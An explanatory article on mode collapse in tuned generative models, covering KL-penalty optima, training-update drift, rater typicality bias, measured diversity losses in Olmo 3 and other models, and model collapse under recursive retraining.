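A common explanation for collapse is that the penalty uses the reverse KL divergence. Reverse KL averages over the model's own outputs, so it penalises the model for producing outputs that the other distribution lacks. Forward KL averages over the other distribution's outputs, so it penalises the model for leaving some of them out. If a single bell curve is fitted to data with two separate peaks, minimising reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, while minimising forward KL stretches it across both. Textbooks therefore call reverse KL mode-seeking and forward KL mass-covering.

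GX-Chen and colleagues show why this diagnosis is incomplete. The bell curve cannot match every peak because it has only one. A flexible enough model can bring either divergence to zero, and then it reproduces every peak. Tuning with the usual penalty does amount to minimising a reverse KL divergence from π*, as derived above. But a flexible model that did this perfectly would reproduce π*, so any mode missing from the result would already be missing from π*.

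Using forward KL as the penalty changes the optimum to β π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Equal rewards still leave the reference ratio unchanged. In the pet example, with its reward gap of 0.1, the share of dogs at the optimum is:

| β | Reverse KL penalty | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.1% | 72.0% |
| 0.1 | 86.4% | 83.7% |
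| 0.01 | 99.998% | 97.2% |
| 0.001 | all but about 1 in 6 × 10^43 | 99.7% |

Both penalties allow collapse when β is small, but under the forward penalty it happens much more slowly as β falls. The 2025 text of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* says that coverage depends primarily on the penalty's strength and on the sizes of the rewards and reference probabilities, and it plays down the type of penalty. The later conference abstract lists the type among the factors that jointly determine the optimum, and the pet example supports that wording.

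### What a guarantee against collapse covers

Other papers offer proofs that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, which seems to contradict this. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains one model to insert subtle errors into mathematical solutions and another to detect them, an arrangement similar to a GAN. An appendix uses the same π* to prove that the penalty keeps the error-writing model from collapsing. If the reference model gives every answer some probability, multiplying by an exponential can't make any of those probabilities zero, so the tuned model never rules an answer out completely.

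This is correct and compatible with the factor of e^100. If two answers start out equally likely, the worse one ends with a probability of about 4 × 10^−44. A billion samples a second since the Big Bang would almost certainly never include it. The collision ratio would be 2, the highest possible when the target is an even split between two answers. Juneja and colleagues also note that the model concentrates near the best actions as the penalty's weight approaches zero. Their theorem rules out a probability of exactly zero, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues are concerned with whether users would ever see the answer.

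These two meanings can differ widely in real models. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested prompts for which every option should be equally likely. More than 94% of calls returned the same option. For some prompts, the candidate tokens' scores differed by more than 14, which corresponds to odds of more than a million to one. Softmax never outputs an exact zero, so these models satisfy the theorem's condition even though they return almost no variety.

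*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) uses "prevents" in yet another sense. It concerns training without an answer key, where an answer is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of the model's own attempts. A model can earn that reward by giving the same answer every time. The proposed method masks the answer's tokens during updates and trains only on the reasoning before them. Its theorem is that this masking prevents global mode collapse. The proof relies on a lemma that making the reasoning uniform to force agreement would incur a KL penalty that grows with the length of the reasoning. This penalty discourages one route to collapse, provided that the uniform reasoning departs from the reference model at a constant fraction of its tokens, but it doesn't guarantee any particular spread of answers.

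Korbak and colleagues claim that the penalty maintains diversity. This is true when β is large compared with the differences in reward, but not at the smaller values that developers often choose.

### Models that cannot represent the optimum

The argument so far assumes that a model can represent any distribution. Dymetman asks what happens when it can't, in the case where a checker scores each answer 1 or 0. As β approaches zero, π* approaches what he calls the filtered model, which is the base model with its wrong answers removed and its correct ones in their original proportions. This would be an excellent result, since it would eliminate errors without reducing the variety among correct answers.

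However, the filtered model may be hard to learn. A language model can learn a single correct answer by memorising the next token at each position, but to reproduce the filtered model it must get the probabilities right at every point where correct answers branch. For some simple checkers, no model that writes one token at a time can do this. If the language model cannot learn the filtered model, training with a small β rewards any gain in correctness far more than closeness to the base model, and the easiest way to be almost always correct is to repeat a few safe answers.

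Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, that count as correct if the first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct, and the base model produces a correct one about 35% of the time. The tuned model generates each symbol from only the previous one, so it has no direct way to match the last symbol to the first. At β = 0.2 it puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by repeating the previous symbol. At β = 0.1 it puts 97% on 000 alone. The effective number of sequences, measured as the exponential of entropy, is about 7.4 for the filtered model and about 1.2 for the model tuned at β = 0.1.

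A model with the same limitation can stay much closer to the filtered model, but the closest version, measured by forward KL divergence, is correct only about 39% of the time. The collapse in this example is therefore partly a real trade-off between variety and correctness, and a small β always favours correctness. Large language models are far less restricted than this one, and Dymetman describes his conclusion about larger models as a qualitative prediction rather than a formal guarantee.

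He also derives the β needed to reach a chosen accuracy, which depends on how accurate the base model is. If the base model is right 10% of the time, β = 0.23 is enough to raise this to 90% in the ideal case. At β = 0.1 the ideal figure is already 99.96%, so lowering β further would barely improve accuracy and would add to the pressure towards a few safe answers.

### How training updates favour the leading answer

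Training can fail to reach the optimum even when the model can represent it. When Dymetman let the tuned model condition on both earlier symbols, it could represent the filtered model exactly, but gradient ascent from the base model still collapsed at small β.

An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to output either 1 or 2 at random, giving both answers the same reward, and repeated this with several values of β and several random seeds. With the ordinary objective, every run but one ended up producing a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the base model already favoured, which implies that a few settled on 2. At the optimum, 1 would have remained more likely than 2 by the same ratio as in the base model, so the formula for π* cannot explain the runs that ended on 2, and something in the training process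 must have moved them there.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) propose a mechanism in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. They study gradient ascent on the average reward, with no KL penalty, for a model that has one adjustable score per answer and turns the scores into probabilities by softmax. The ratio between answers i and j then changes at the rate

d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

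where a is an answer's advantage, its reward minus the current average. Each advantage is multiplied by the answer's own probability, because the model practises common answers more often. Two equally good answers have the same advantage, but the commoner one receives the larger update, which makes it commoner still. In the simpler equation from *DiverseGRPO*, equally rewarded modes keep their ratio.

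The effect can be large. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 14% of the time, another 6%, and a single wrong answer 80%, so the leading answer makes up 70% of its correct answers. Solving the equation shows that this share rises to 89% by the time the model is right 90% of the time, and to 95% by the time it is right 98% of the time. The drift slows as the wrong answer disappears, because the advantages of both correct answers shrink towards zero.

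Sinha and colleagues tested the idea on a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. They trained the model with an entropy bonus and GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Flow-GRPO adapts for images. The model found both destinations early, but by the end it went to the one with 35 paths nearly 100% of the time. An answer that a language model can reach through many chains of reasoning could gain a similar advantage.

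They call collapse inevitable under this objective, but that claim is too strong for training with a KL penalty. Their theorem covers only the average reward, and they acknowledge that a penalty opposes the drift if developers tune it carefully. When answers are equally good, the optimum with a penalty keeps the ratio of their probabilities in the reference model, so the penalty pulls a drifting model back toward that ratio. If the penalty's weight, β, is small, the pull is weak, and training may end before it has much effect. Real networks also share parameters between answers, unlike the model in the theorem, so the calculated figures only indicate how strong the drift can be.

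### Raters prefer familiar text

Different answers often receive equal rewards when a program checks them, but rarely when people judge them. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters systematically favour conventional text and that this typicality bias breaks ties in favour of the most common answer. They draw on psychological findings that people tend to like what is familiar and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

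They model the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

plus a noise term, where r_true is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. The base model's log probability stands in for familiarity, since the base model learned to predict an enormous amount of ordinary text. To estimate α they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and measured how far the more probable response was also rated more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a margin of 0.07.

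Substituting this reward into the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Among answers of equal real quality, this has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/γ, applied to whole answers instead of single tokens. A γ of about 3.5 turns a 70:30 split into 95:5. With α = 0.57, γ reaches that value at β = 0.23, and at β = 0.1 the same 70:30 split would become 99.7:0.3. These figures are only illustrative, because the team estimated α from the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer.

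A perfect reward model would not remove the bias, because it would accurately learn the raters' preferences, including their preference for familiar text. More data would not help either, as Skobelev and colleagues note, because the bias is a property of the population of raters, not a sampling error.

The HelpSteer result is good evidence that raters favour probable text, but weaker evidence that they are wrong to do so. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity, relevance or completeness, and the clearer one may also be more probable under the base model. Some of α could therefore reflect real quality. *Verbalized Sampling* says in its ICML abstract that the bias plays a central role in mode collapse. The regression and the formula make that plausible, but measuring how much of the collapse the bias causes would require comparing models tuned with and without it. The bias also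 cannot explain the collapse in the experiment with 1s and 2s, where a program gave the rewards.

### How a majority becomes near unanimity

Preference tuning can suppress minority views even when raters have no bias towards familiar text. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove this in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. In their opening example, a population splits 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% over which of four policies would best reduce income inequality. A model that chose the first policy 99% of the time would be giving the most popular answer but representing the population badly.

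The proof combines the KL-regularised optimum with the usual way of learning rewards from comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a share p of raters prefers answer y to answer y′, the reward gap between them is log(p/(1 − p)). Dividing the gap by β and taking the exponential gives the odds at the optimum:

π*(y)/π*(y′) = π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

The result also holds for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the population's odds to a power between 10 and 100. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, the majority's answer receives:

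| Raters' split | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51:49 | 51% | 60% | 98.2% |
| 60:40 | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.99% |
| 80:20 | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

The optimum matches the raters' shares only at β = 1. Slocum and colleagues also apply the result to wording, and argue that a tuned model would choose one of two synonyms nearly all the time even if people hardly cared which it used. This would happen only if people had at least a slight preference and β were small. If preferences were exactly tied, the tuned model would keep the reference model's ratio, and a 51:49 preference has only a modest effect at β = 0.1.

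Soft Preference Learning is a tuning method whose developers attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty, specifically to its use of a single weight, β, for two terms. KL(π‖π_ref) is the cross-entropy between the tuned model and the reference model, which keeps answers plausible, minus the entropy of the tuned model, which keeps them varied. Lowering β to give the reward more influence therefore also weakens the incentive for variety, and removing the penalty entirely would leave only the single best answer. Soft Preference Learning instead gives the two terms separate weights.

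Amplifying a majority can also be useful. Raters disagree in 37% of cases in the preference dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, and the researchers cite work attributing much of this disagreement to random error. If most raters recognise the better answer and the rest make mistakes, raising the odds to a high power works like a majority vote and removes the mistakes. But on a question of taste or political values, the same calculation nearly eliminates an answer that a fifth of the population prefers. The comparisons record only which answer each rater chose, so the training objective treats mistakes and real differences in preference the same way.

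## How much variety language models have lost

Measurements only partly support the idea, suggested by the theory of rewards and KL penalties, that language models lose variety mainly in preference tuning and reinforcement learning. In the Olmo 3 family, the largest losses came earlier, in supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward. An early report of mode collapse in a commercial language model had already described the same unexpected result.

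### The dispute over text-davinci-002

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post on LessWrong, compared two OpenAI models: davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. Given the prompt "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 repeatedly replied that the question has no one answer, often assigning more than 99% probability to each token. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97.

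A lower temperature alone does not explain this loss of variety, because raising the temperature did not restore it. At a temperature of 1.4 the answers about bugs hardly changed, and at 1.9 they turned into nonsense before any sensible alternative appeared. When the experimenter rewrote a sentence in the middle of an answer, the model continued sensibly from the new sentence but usually returned to almost the same closing line. Some variety remained, however. When the prompt imitated a Python session, text-davinci-002 gave more evenly distributed random numbers than davinci did.

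The post's original title attributed mode collapse to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of preference tuning. The author later added a correction after hearing from several credible sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on highly rated sample answers, a form of supervised fine-tuning. Other researchers then tried some of the same prompts on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The preference for 97 did not recur, and on one prompt the base model had the lowest entropy of the three models they compared. The researchers knew of no strong argument that RLHF should cause more collapse than fine-tuning on examples.

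Their test was also small, covering only a few prompts and mostly measuring the entropy of a single number. One reader objected that a model can have many options for each next word and still end every story the same way. OpenAI had published little about how it trained these models, so outsiders could not trace the differences to a particular stage of training.

### Losses at each stage of training

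Olmo 3 removes that obstacle because its developers released the training data along with a copy of the model after every stage. Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 copies, each with about 7 billion parameters. One is the base model. Three belong to the Think lineage, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and three to the Instruct lineage, which answers directly. Both lineages went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The remaining six, called RL-Zero, were trained from the base model using only reinforcement learning, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a general mixture.

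The team sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, including news summaries, mathematics, programming, fiction and questions on which people's values differ. They removed any reasoning text and measured the average embedding distance between the final answers. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
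|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The average distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the finished Think model and 0.11 in the Instruct model. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 effective outputs out of 16 to about 1.8. The lowest possible score is 1, so by this measure the tuned models lost two-thirds of the variety they could lose. Some of the loss was only the removal of wrong answers, and that share differs widely between tasks.

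### What the training examples contribute

Supervised fine-tuning does not inherently make a model drop modes. Its loss averages over the example answers, not the model's own outputs, so a model that ignored some of the examples would have a higher loss, as a diffusion model would. Fine-tuning therefore pulls the model towards whatever spread the examples have. In the Think lineage that spread was narrow, because two other language models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, had written the 2.3 million example answers. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the 62-point drop to the uniformity of those answers. The Think model collapsed relative to the base model, which had learned from the writing of a great many people, but it might not have collapsed relative to the answers it was fine-tuned on.

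The Instruct examples came from more sources, including several generations of OpenAI's GPT models. However, the Instruct model's fine-tuning started from the Think model, which had just lost 62% of its diversity, rather than from a base model. The new examples reduced that loss to 38%, recovering about two-fifths of the lost diversity. This shows that further fine-tuning can restore some of the diversity a model has lost.

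The comparison is weaker evidence about why variety was lost. Besides having a different number of teachers, the Instruct set leaves out the reasoning and adds examples of calling software functions. Retraining a collapsed model may also have separate effects, as the team acknowledges. A cleaner test would be to train two copies of one base model on the same prompts, one with answers from two teachers and the other with answers from many. Karouzos and colleagues leave direct tests of the data to future work.

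DPO removed 23 points from the Instruct model, more than a third of the diversity it still had. It removed 4 points from the Think model, about a tenth of what was left. The team suggests that DPO has little effect on a collapsed model because the preferred and rejected answers are both close to the model's most likely answer. On three tasks in mathematics and code, DPO slightly increased the Think model's diversity. But the preference data also differed between the lineages, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the starting point.

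The two lineages lost variety in different ways but ended up almost equally narrow. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data affects when and how sharply a model loses variety, but not how much remains at the end. If so, broader examples would slow the decline without preventing it. Two lineages that share an ancestor are weak evidence that models in general end up this narrow, and the advice to draw examples from many teachers rests on the same two.

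### Reinforcement learning from the base model

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity, partly because they stayed close to the base model. They improved much less than Instruct and Think. On a set of school mathematics problems, they were right on between 50% and 61% of single attempts, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. The judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, as expected, since none of their training rewards concerned fiction.

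Diversity also depended on the type of reward. Models rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, while those rewarded for working code kept 88%. Reinforcement learning could greatly reduce diversity on tasks it rewarded directly. In the Instruct lineage, it removed 37% of the base model's diversity on the school mathematics problems, the largest loss on any task from a stage other than supervised fine-tuning.

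That loss fits the mechanism that Sinha and colleagues propose, in which the correct answer that is already most likely gains probability at the expense of equally correct ones. The Think lineage fits less well, because diversity rose on most tasks during reinforcement learning, chiefly in code and summaries, even though the training used no KL penalty. An average-reward objective allows this rise, since any mix of equally good answers earns the same average reward, but it gives no reason to expect it. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the model's answers already varied so little that exploration could only make them more varied. The gain was small, about 5% of the diversity lost.

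### Why removing the visible reasoning restored nothing

A model that always reasons in the same style might reach the same answer each time. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues began each response from the three Think models with an empty reasoning section, so that the models answered immediately. This barely changed diversity at any stage of training. Even the largest gains were small compared with the gaps between the Think and base models. The average distance rose by 0.025 on instructions with checkable constraints, where the gap was 0.153, and by 0.046 in fiction, where the gap was 0.34. Accuracy fell by 8% on the checkable instructions, 18% on school mathematics and 32% on one set of programming problems.

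This is because training had already concentrated the weights on a few answers. The reasoning helps the model reach those answers without mistakes, particularly on hard problems, but it does not create the preference for them. The Instruct models support this explanation, since they write no reasoning and their answers are just as narrow.

Training had not prepared the Think models for an empty reasoning section, so the test shows how they behave under an unfamiliar condition. It also measures only final answers, so it would miss differences in reasoning between two attempts that reach the same result. Testing one inference-time change cannot establish the team's broader conclusion that nothing done at inference time alone can address the collapse.

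The size of the loss also depends on how difference is measured. On questions of value, the Think model lost 78% of its embedding distance. But when the team compared answers using a model trained to detect whether one text implies or contradicts another, Think's answers still contradicted each other more than they agreed, while Instruct's did not. Neither measure shows whether Think kept several points of view but phrased them alike, or is simply inconsistent.

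### The Artificial Hivemind

The Olmo 3 results cover one small family of models. Jiang and colleagues tested more than 70 models and reported results for 25 of them in detail. They collected requests that people had sent to a GPT-4 chatbot, kept 26,070 that have many reasonable answers, and ran 100 of these on the models. The average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases and above 0.9 in about 44%.

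The resemblance between different companies' models is harder to explain. DeepSeek-V3 and a late-2024 version of GPT-4o had an average similarity of 0.81, and their descriptions of a line of phone cases shared whole phrases. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and training on other models' text as possible causes, but they couldn't test either because the developers keep their training data secret. They warn that combining several models may therefore add less variety than hoped.

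Their best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. They plotted 50 responses from each of the 25 models in two dimensions and saw two groups, a large one that compares time to a river and a smaller one that compares it to a weaver. They call these "two primary clusters" in one version of the paper and visually prominent regions of the plot in another. The second description is easier to defend.

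Schaeffer and colleagues found that the two-cluster description is wrong for both newer models and the original data. In their own sample of 15 models, a two-dimensional plot of this kind preserved only 25% to 41% of the variation in the embeddings, so it could easily make separate groups look like one. The responses have one dominant metaphor and a long tail of rarer ones, which is more lopsided than two clusters would be. The newer models used the river in 80.5% of responses and also offered many rarer comparisons. In 2,150 responses that the team labelled from 43 of the original models, the river appeared in 90.2%, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in only 3.3%.

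The choice of time as a topic also made low diversity easier to find. Schaeffer and colleagues chose 11 other topics in advance, such as love, travel and the internet, and responses from the same model were less diverse on time than on any of them. Averaged over all 12 topics, responses from the same model still had a similarity of 0.805, so the original measurement holds up on newer models.

The meaning of that number is less certain, because 20% to 32% of same-request pairs with different ideas also pass 0.8, and neither team has human answers to compare with the models'. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so a model that reproduced people's habits would use it often. Of the responses that offered a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river, so two of them picked at random would both use it about 72% of the time. If people chose the river just as often, there would be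 little or no mode collapse here. If they chose it 30% of the time and hardly ever repeated any other metaphor, their answers would match about 9% of the time, and the collision ratio would be about 8. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot on three prompts to find out how people answer, but they did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

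The evidence on similarity between models also lacks a human baseline. Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 responses to each request, 50 from each of 25 models, and took the 50 that were most alike. About eight models appeared among them. The number would be one if every model wrote in its own separate way, and about 22 if the models were interchangeable. Nobody has measured how many of 25 human authors would appear in the same test.

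The two teams also disagree about whether models can still produce the lost variety. Jiang and colleagues tried one sampling rule, found that most of the similarity persisted, and emphasised changes to training. Schaeffer and colleagues instead changed the prompt, for example by asking the model to write as a poet known for startling images. All five rewordings they tried raised embedding diversity in most comparisons. With the strongest rewording, the most common idea's share of the answers that could be classified fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, and the team did not assess quality. So prompts can make a dominant answer less common, but this experiment is not good evidence that they produce many more ideas.

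### Facts compared with a web search

There is no single correct metaphor, and a model that repeats one does little obvious harm. A narrow choice of facts could matter more if many people learn about a subject from the same models. In *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured how many different claims about the world 27 models make. They inserted each of 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, into 200 prompt templates drawn from real conversations, to simulate many people asking about one subject in their own ways.

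A language model split the 1.7 million responses into about 70 million short claims. The team grouped claims that imply each other, because embedding similarity is a poor guide to whether two sentences state the same fact. For example, a sentence that calls Claude Shannon the father of information theory and one that denies it have a similarity of 0.94. The diversity score is the effective number of claims, calculated from entropy.

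For comparison, Wright and colleagues took the first 20 and the first 40 usable pages that Google returned for each topic's name. A sample of a given size captures less of a varied source than of a repetitive one, so comparing equal samples would understate the difference in variety. The team therefore estimated how much of each source its sample had captured, largely from the number of claims that appeared only once, and trimmed the larger samples until they were only as complete as the least complete sample from any model. The web samples were usually even less complete, so the search scores are probably too low.

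The paper gives the scores for GPT-5 and the 40 pages directly. The others below follow from its regression estimates.

| Source | Effective number of claims | Compared with 40 pages |
|---|---|---|
| 40 web pages | 3,110 | |
| GPT-5, the most diverse model | 2,621 | 16% lower |
| 20 web pages | about 2,330 | 25% lower |
| Average model given retrieved web text | about 1,600 | 49% lower |
| Average model on its own | about 940 | 70% lower |

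The University of Copenhagen's press release *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) says GPT-5's information is "at least 18.7 per cent less varied" than Google's, and one version of the paper says nearly the same. GPT-5's score is actually 15.7% lower than the search score. The 18.7% is how much higher the search score is than GPT-5's (3,110/2,621 = 1.187).

That error is small compared with what the headline leaves out. GPT-5 is the best of the 27 models, and the average model without retrieved text falls short by 70%. But GPT-5 scores somewhat above the first 20 pages, so the claim that every model is narrower than a basic web search depends on reading 40 pages. The regression estimates for search are also uncertain by nearly 1,200 claims either way.

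Few people read 40 pages on a topic or send a chatbot 200 prompts about it. The scores describe what a whole population could encounter, and they don't show that a person learns less from one answer than from one page. They also count false claims the same as true ones, which complicates the finding that small models make more varied claims than large ones. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more and so concentrate on the most likely claims. Small models may also make more mistakes, which would add to the variety of their claims.

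Diversity has generally risen since 2023 in the Llama, Gemma and OpenAI families, with sharp increases in Gemma 3 and GPT-5, though the largest Llama models became less diverse and the Qwen models hardly changed. The study doesn't identify what the developers did differently. Giving models retrieved web text raised the average score by about 660 claims, or roughly 70%. The team had shuffled the relevant passages so that different prompts would draw on different ones, so a product that always retrieves the same top passages might gain less.

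Retrieval helped more for countries whose topics had more varied search results, and the United States gained more than most. The team also matched the models' claims to Wikipedia articles in English and in local languages. The claims matched the English articles significantly more than the local ones in five of the eight countries compared, and significantly less in none. A model asked in English therefore tends to omit facts recorded mainly in another language.

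Wright and colleagues also found that models from different families made quite different sets of claims, and they suggest consulting several. Despite the apparent conflict with the warning from Jiang and colleagues, both results can hold, because models may state the same few facts first and differ in the thousands of rarer ones. Some of the difference probably also comes from sampling, since even two samples from the same model would partly differ when many claims appear only once.

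### Which models these figures cover

Only the Olmo 3 results strictly measure a loss, because they compare the same model before and after tuning. Those models have 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models, so we can't assume the same percentages apply to the larger ones. Jiang and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and the newest model in the Copenhagen study is GPT-5. Schaeffer and colleagues tested more recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, but only on short metaphors.

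Across these models, tuned models concentrate on a few contents when many would do. The concentration appears in embeddings, in small categories such as the river, and in individual factual claims, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of one measure. How far it exceeds the concentration of human answers varies by task, and Skobelev and colleagues found two models that began more varied than human programmers. If a developer keeps a commercial model's base model private, estimating the variety lost to tuning would need other evidence of what the base model could produce.

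## How a small imbalance grows through specialisation and retraining

Olmo 3's reasoning version lost most of its diversity while learning from other models' answers. If each generation of models learns from the previous generation's answers, a small imbalance can grow at every step. A model that handles the common case slightly better than other cases is enough to start the process.

### Better at dogs, so more dogs

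The animal model must divide a limited number of parameters between drawing dogs, which are 70% of its training photographs, and drawing cats, which are 30%. Each additional parameter improves the drawings less than the one before. Suppose the quality of a drawing equals the square root of the fraction of parameters used for it. The average quality, weighted by the 70/30 split, is then highest when 84% of the parameters go to dogs, which gives a quality of 0.92 for dogs and 0.39 for cats.

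This affects what the model should draw when the rest of a photograph doesn't show which animal is missing. If a dog and a cat are equally likely, the model should draw a dog. A wrong guess fails either way, but a correct dog scores higher than a correct cat because the model draws dogs better. At these levels of quality, a dog is the better choice unless the chance of a cat is above 70%. The output therefore contains more dogs than the photographs did. A second model trained on this output gets fewer examples of cats, devotes less capacity to them and favours dogs even more.

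A model can favour a case that isn't the most common one. If dogs, cats and frogs are equally common, the capacity used to draw fur helps with both dogs and cats, so the model draws them better than frogs and favours them. If cats are easier to draw than dogs, the model may favour cats even while spending more capacity on dogs.

People can fall into the same loop. Suppose a philanthropist receives 70 global health proposals for every 30 on animal welfare and hires a grant-maker who is slightly better at judging the health ones. As a result, the grant-maker's awards split 75:25. She then trains two new colleagues on those awards, and they become more specialised still. A band with seven pop songs and five rock songs on its first album might have nine and three on its second and no rock on its third. A castaway hunts when it is sunny, which is three-quarters of the time, and fishes when it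 is cloudy. As his hunting improves, he starts to hunt under light cloud, then under heavier cloud, and eventually every day. Any of them could return to the neglected task, but only with enough spare time or money to get through a period of doing it badly.

For image models, the argument depends on training that rewards whichever drawing has the higher expected score. Reward tuning does this, and a GAN's generator is under similar pressure, but diffusion models and base language models are trained on a loss that averages over the training examples. Limited capacity would make those models draw cats worse, but not necessarily less often. Rewarding the best single guess also favours dogs, because a dog is the more likely answer in most photographs. This pressure exists even when the model draws both animals equally well, and unequal skill adds to it.

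### How fast the imbalance grows

The grant-maker's first year moves the odds from 70:30 to 75:25, or from 2.33 to 3, which is the same as raising them to the power 1.3. If every later round does this again, the odds after n rounds are

odds = (70/30)^(1.3ⁿ)

The larger share grows from 70% to 75%, 81%, 87% and 92% over the first four rounds, and in the fifth it passes the collapsed animal model's 95%. With two possible answers, each round has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of 0.77 and training the next model on the samples. An exactly even split would stay even, but a 51:49 split would pass 95:5 in the 17th round.

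Fresh data stops the growth at some point. Suppose part of each round's training data is new photographs, still 70% dogs, and the rest is the previous model's output. The shares eventually settle at these levels:

| Fresh part of each round's data | Dogs in the training data | Dogs in the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 81% |
| 25% | 86% | 91% |
| 10% | 95% | 98% |
| none | 100% | 100% |

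Any steady supply of fresh photographs prevents total collapse, but none of these mixtures brings the output back to 70%.

Keeping the old data slows the growth but doesn't stop it. If each model learns from the original photographs plus an equal-sized batch from every earlier model, the first four rounds give 75%, 78%, 80% and 81%. The output takes about 70 rounds to reach 95%, compared with five when each batch replaces the last. It keeps rising because the original photographs become an ever smaller part of the total. The exponent of 1.3 comes from an invented example, so these figures show the shape of the process but are weak evidence of its speed in real models.

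### Retraining without a preference for the common case

Models can also lose variety over generations of retraining even without a bias towards common outputs. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this model collapse and distinguish two stages in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Models first lose rare outputs (early collapse), then converge on a distribution that has little resemblance to the original, often with much less variety (late collapse).

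The simplest case is a model that reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly. Each generation trains on M samples from the previous one. An output with probability 1/M has about a 37% chance of not appearing in those samples. Once missing, it cannot return, and eventually only one output remains. Each output's chance of being the last one left equals its original share. If the data starts as 70% dogs and 30% cats, 70% of such runs would end with only dogs and 30% with only cats.

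This random loss is slow for common outputs. With 1,000 images per generation, the average chance that two samples show different animals takes about 690 generations to halve, and larger datasets slow the loss further. A systematic tilt like the grant-maker's is just as strong with a billion samples as with a thousand. Shumailov and colleagues also allow for systematic errors, including those from the choice of training objective and from models too limited to represent the data.

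Researchers tested repeated retraining on OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it continue every 64-token passage, fine-tuned the next generation on the continuations, and repeated this for nine generations. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The model fine-tuned on the real text scored 34. When later generations trained on none of the original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When a random 10% of the original text was kept in each round, they found "only minor degradation". But those models also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the real text.

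Later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but they also produced text that it would never have generated. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Some of the narrowing may have come from the team's use of beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step and so favours typical text, much as a low temperature does.

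### Keeping and adding real data

The 2024 result led to predictions that AI developers would run out of usable training data as generated text filled the web. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) objects that many prominent studies unrealistically delete all earlier data after each round. It argues that developers can avoid the most widely discussed scenarios through ordinary practices, such as improving data quality and expanding datasets that mix real and synthetic data.

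*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) had already compared the two policies. Models collapsed when synthetic data replaced real data, but not when it accumulated alongside the real data. One reason is that each new batch is a smaller part of a growing total, so its random errors matter less. However, the paper defines collapse as test error that grows without limit, and it lists collapse to a few modes as a separate, related phenomenon. A model's error can stay bounded even when the model stops generating most of the cats it used to. The experiments also used randomly sampled synthetic data, and the paper leaves deterministic generation, which would favour the most probable outputs, for future work.

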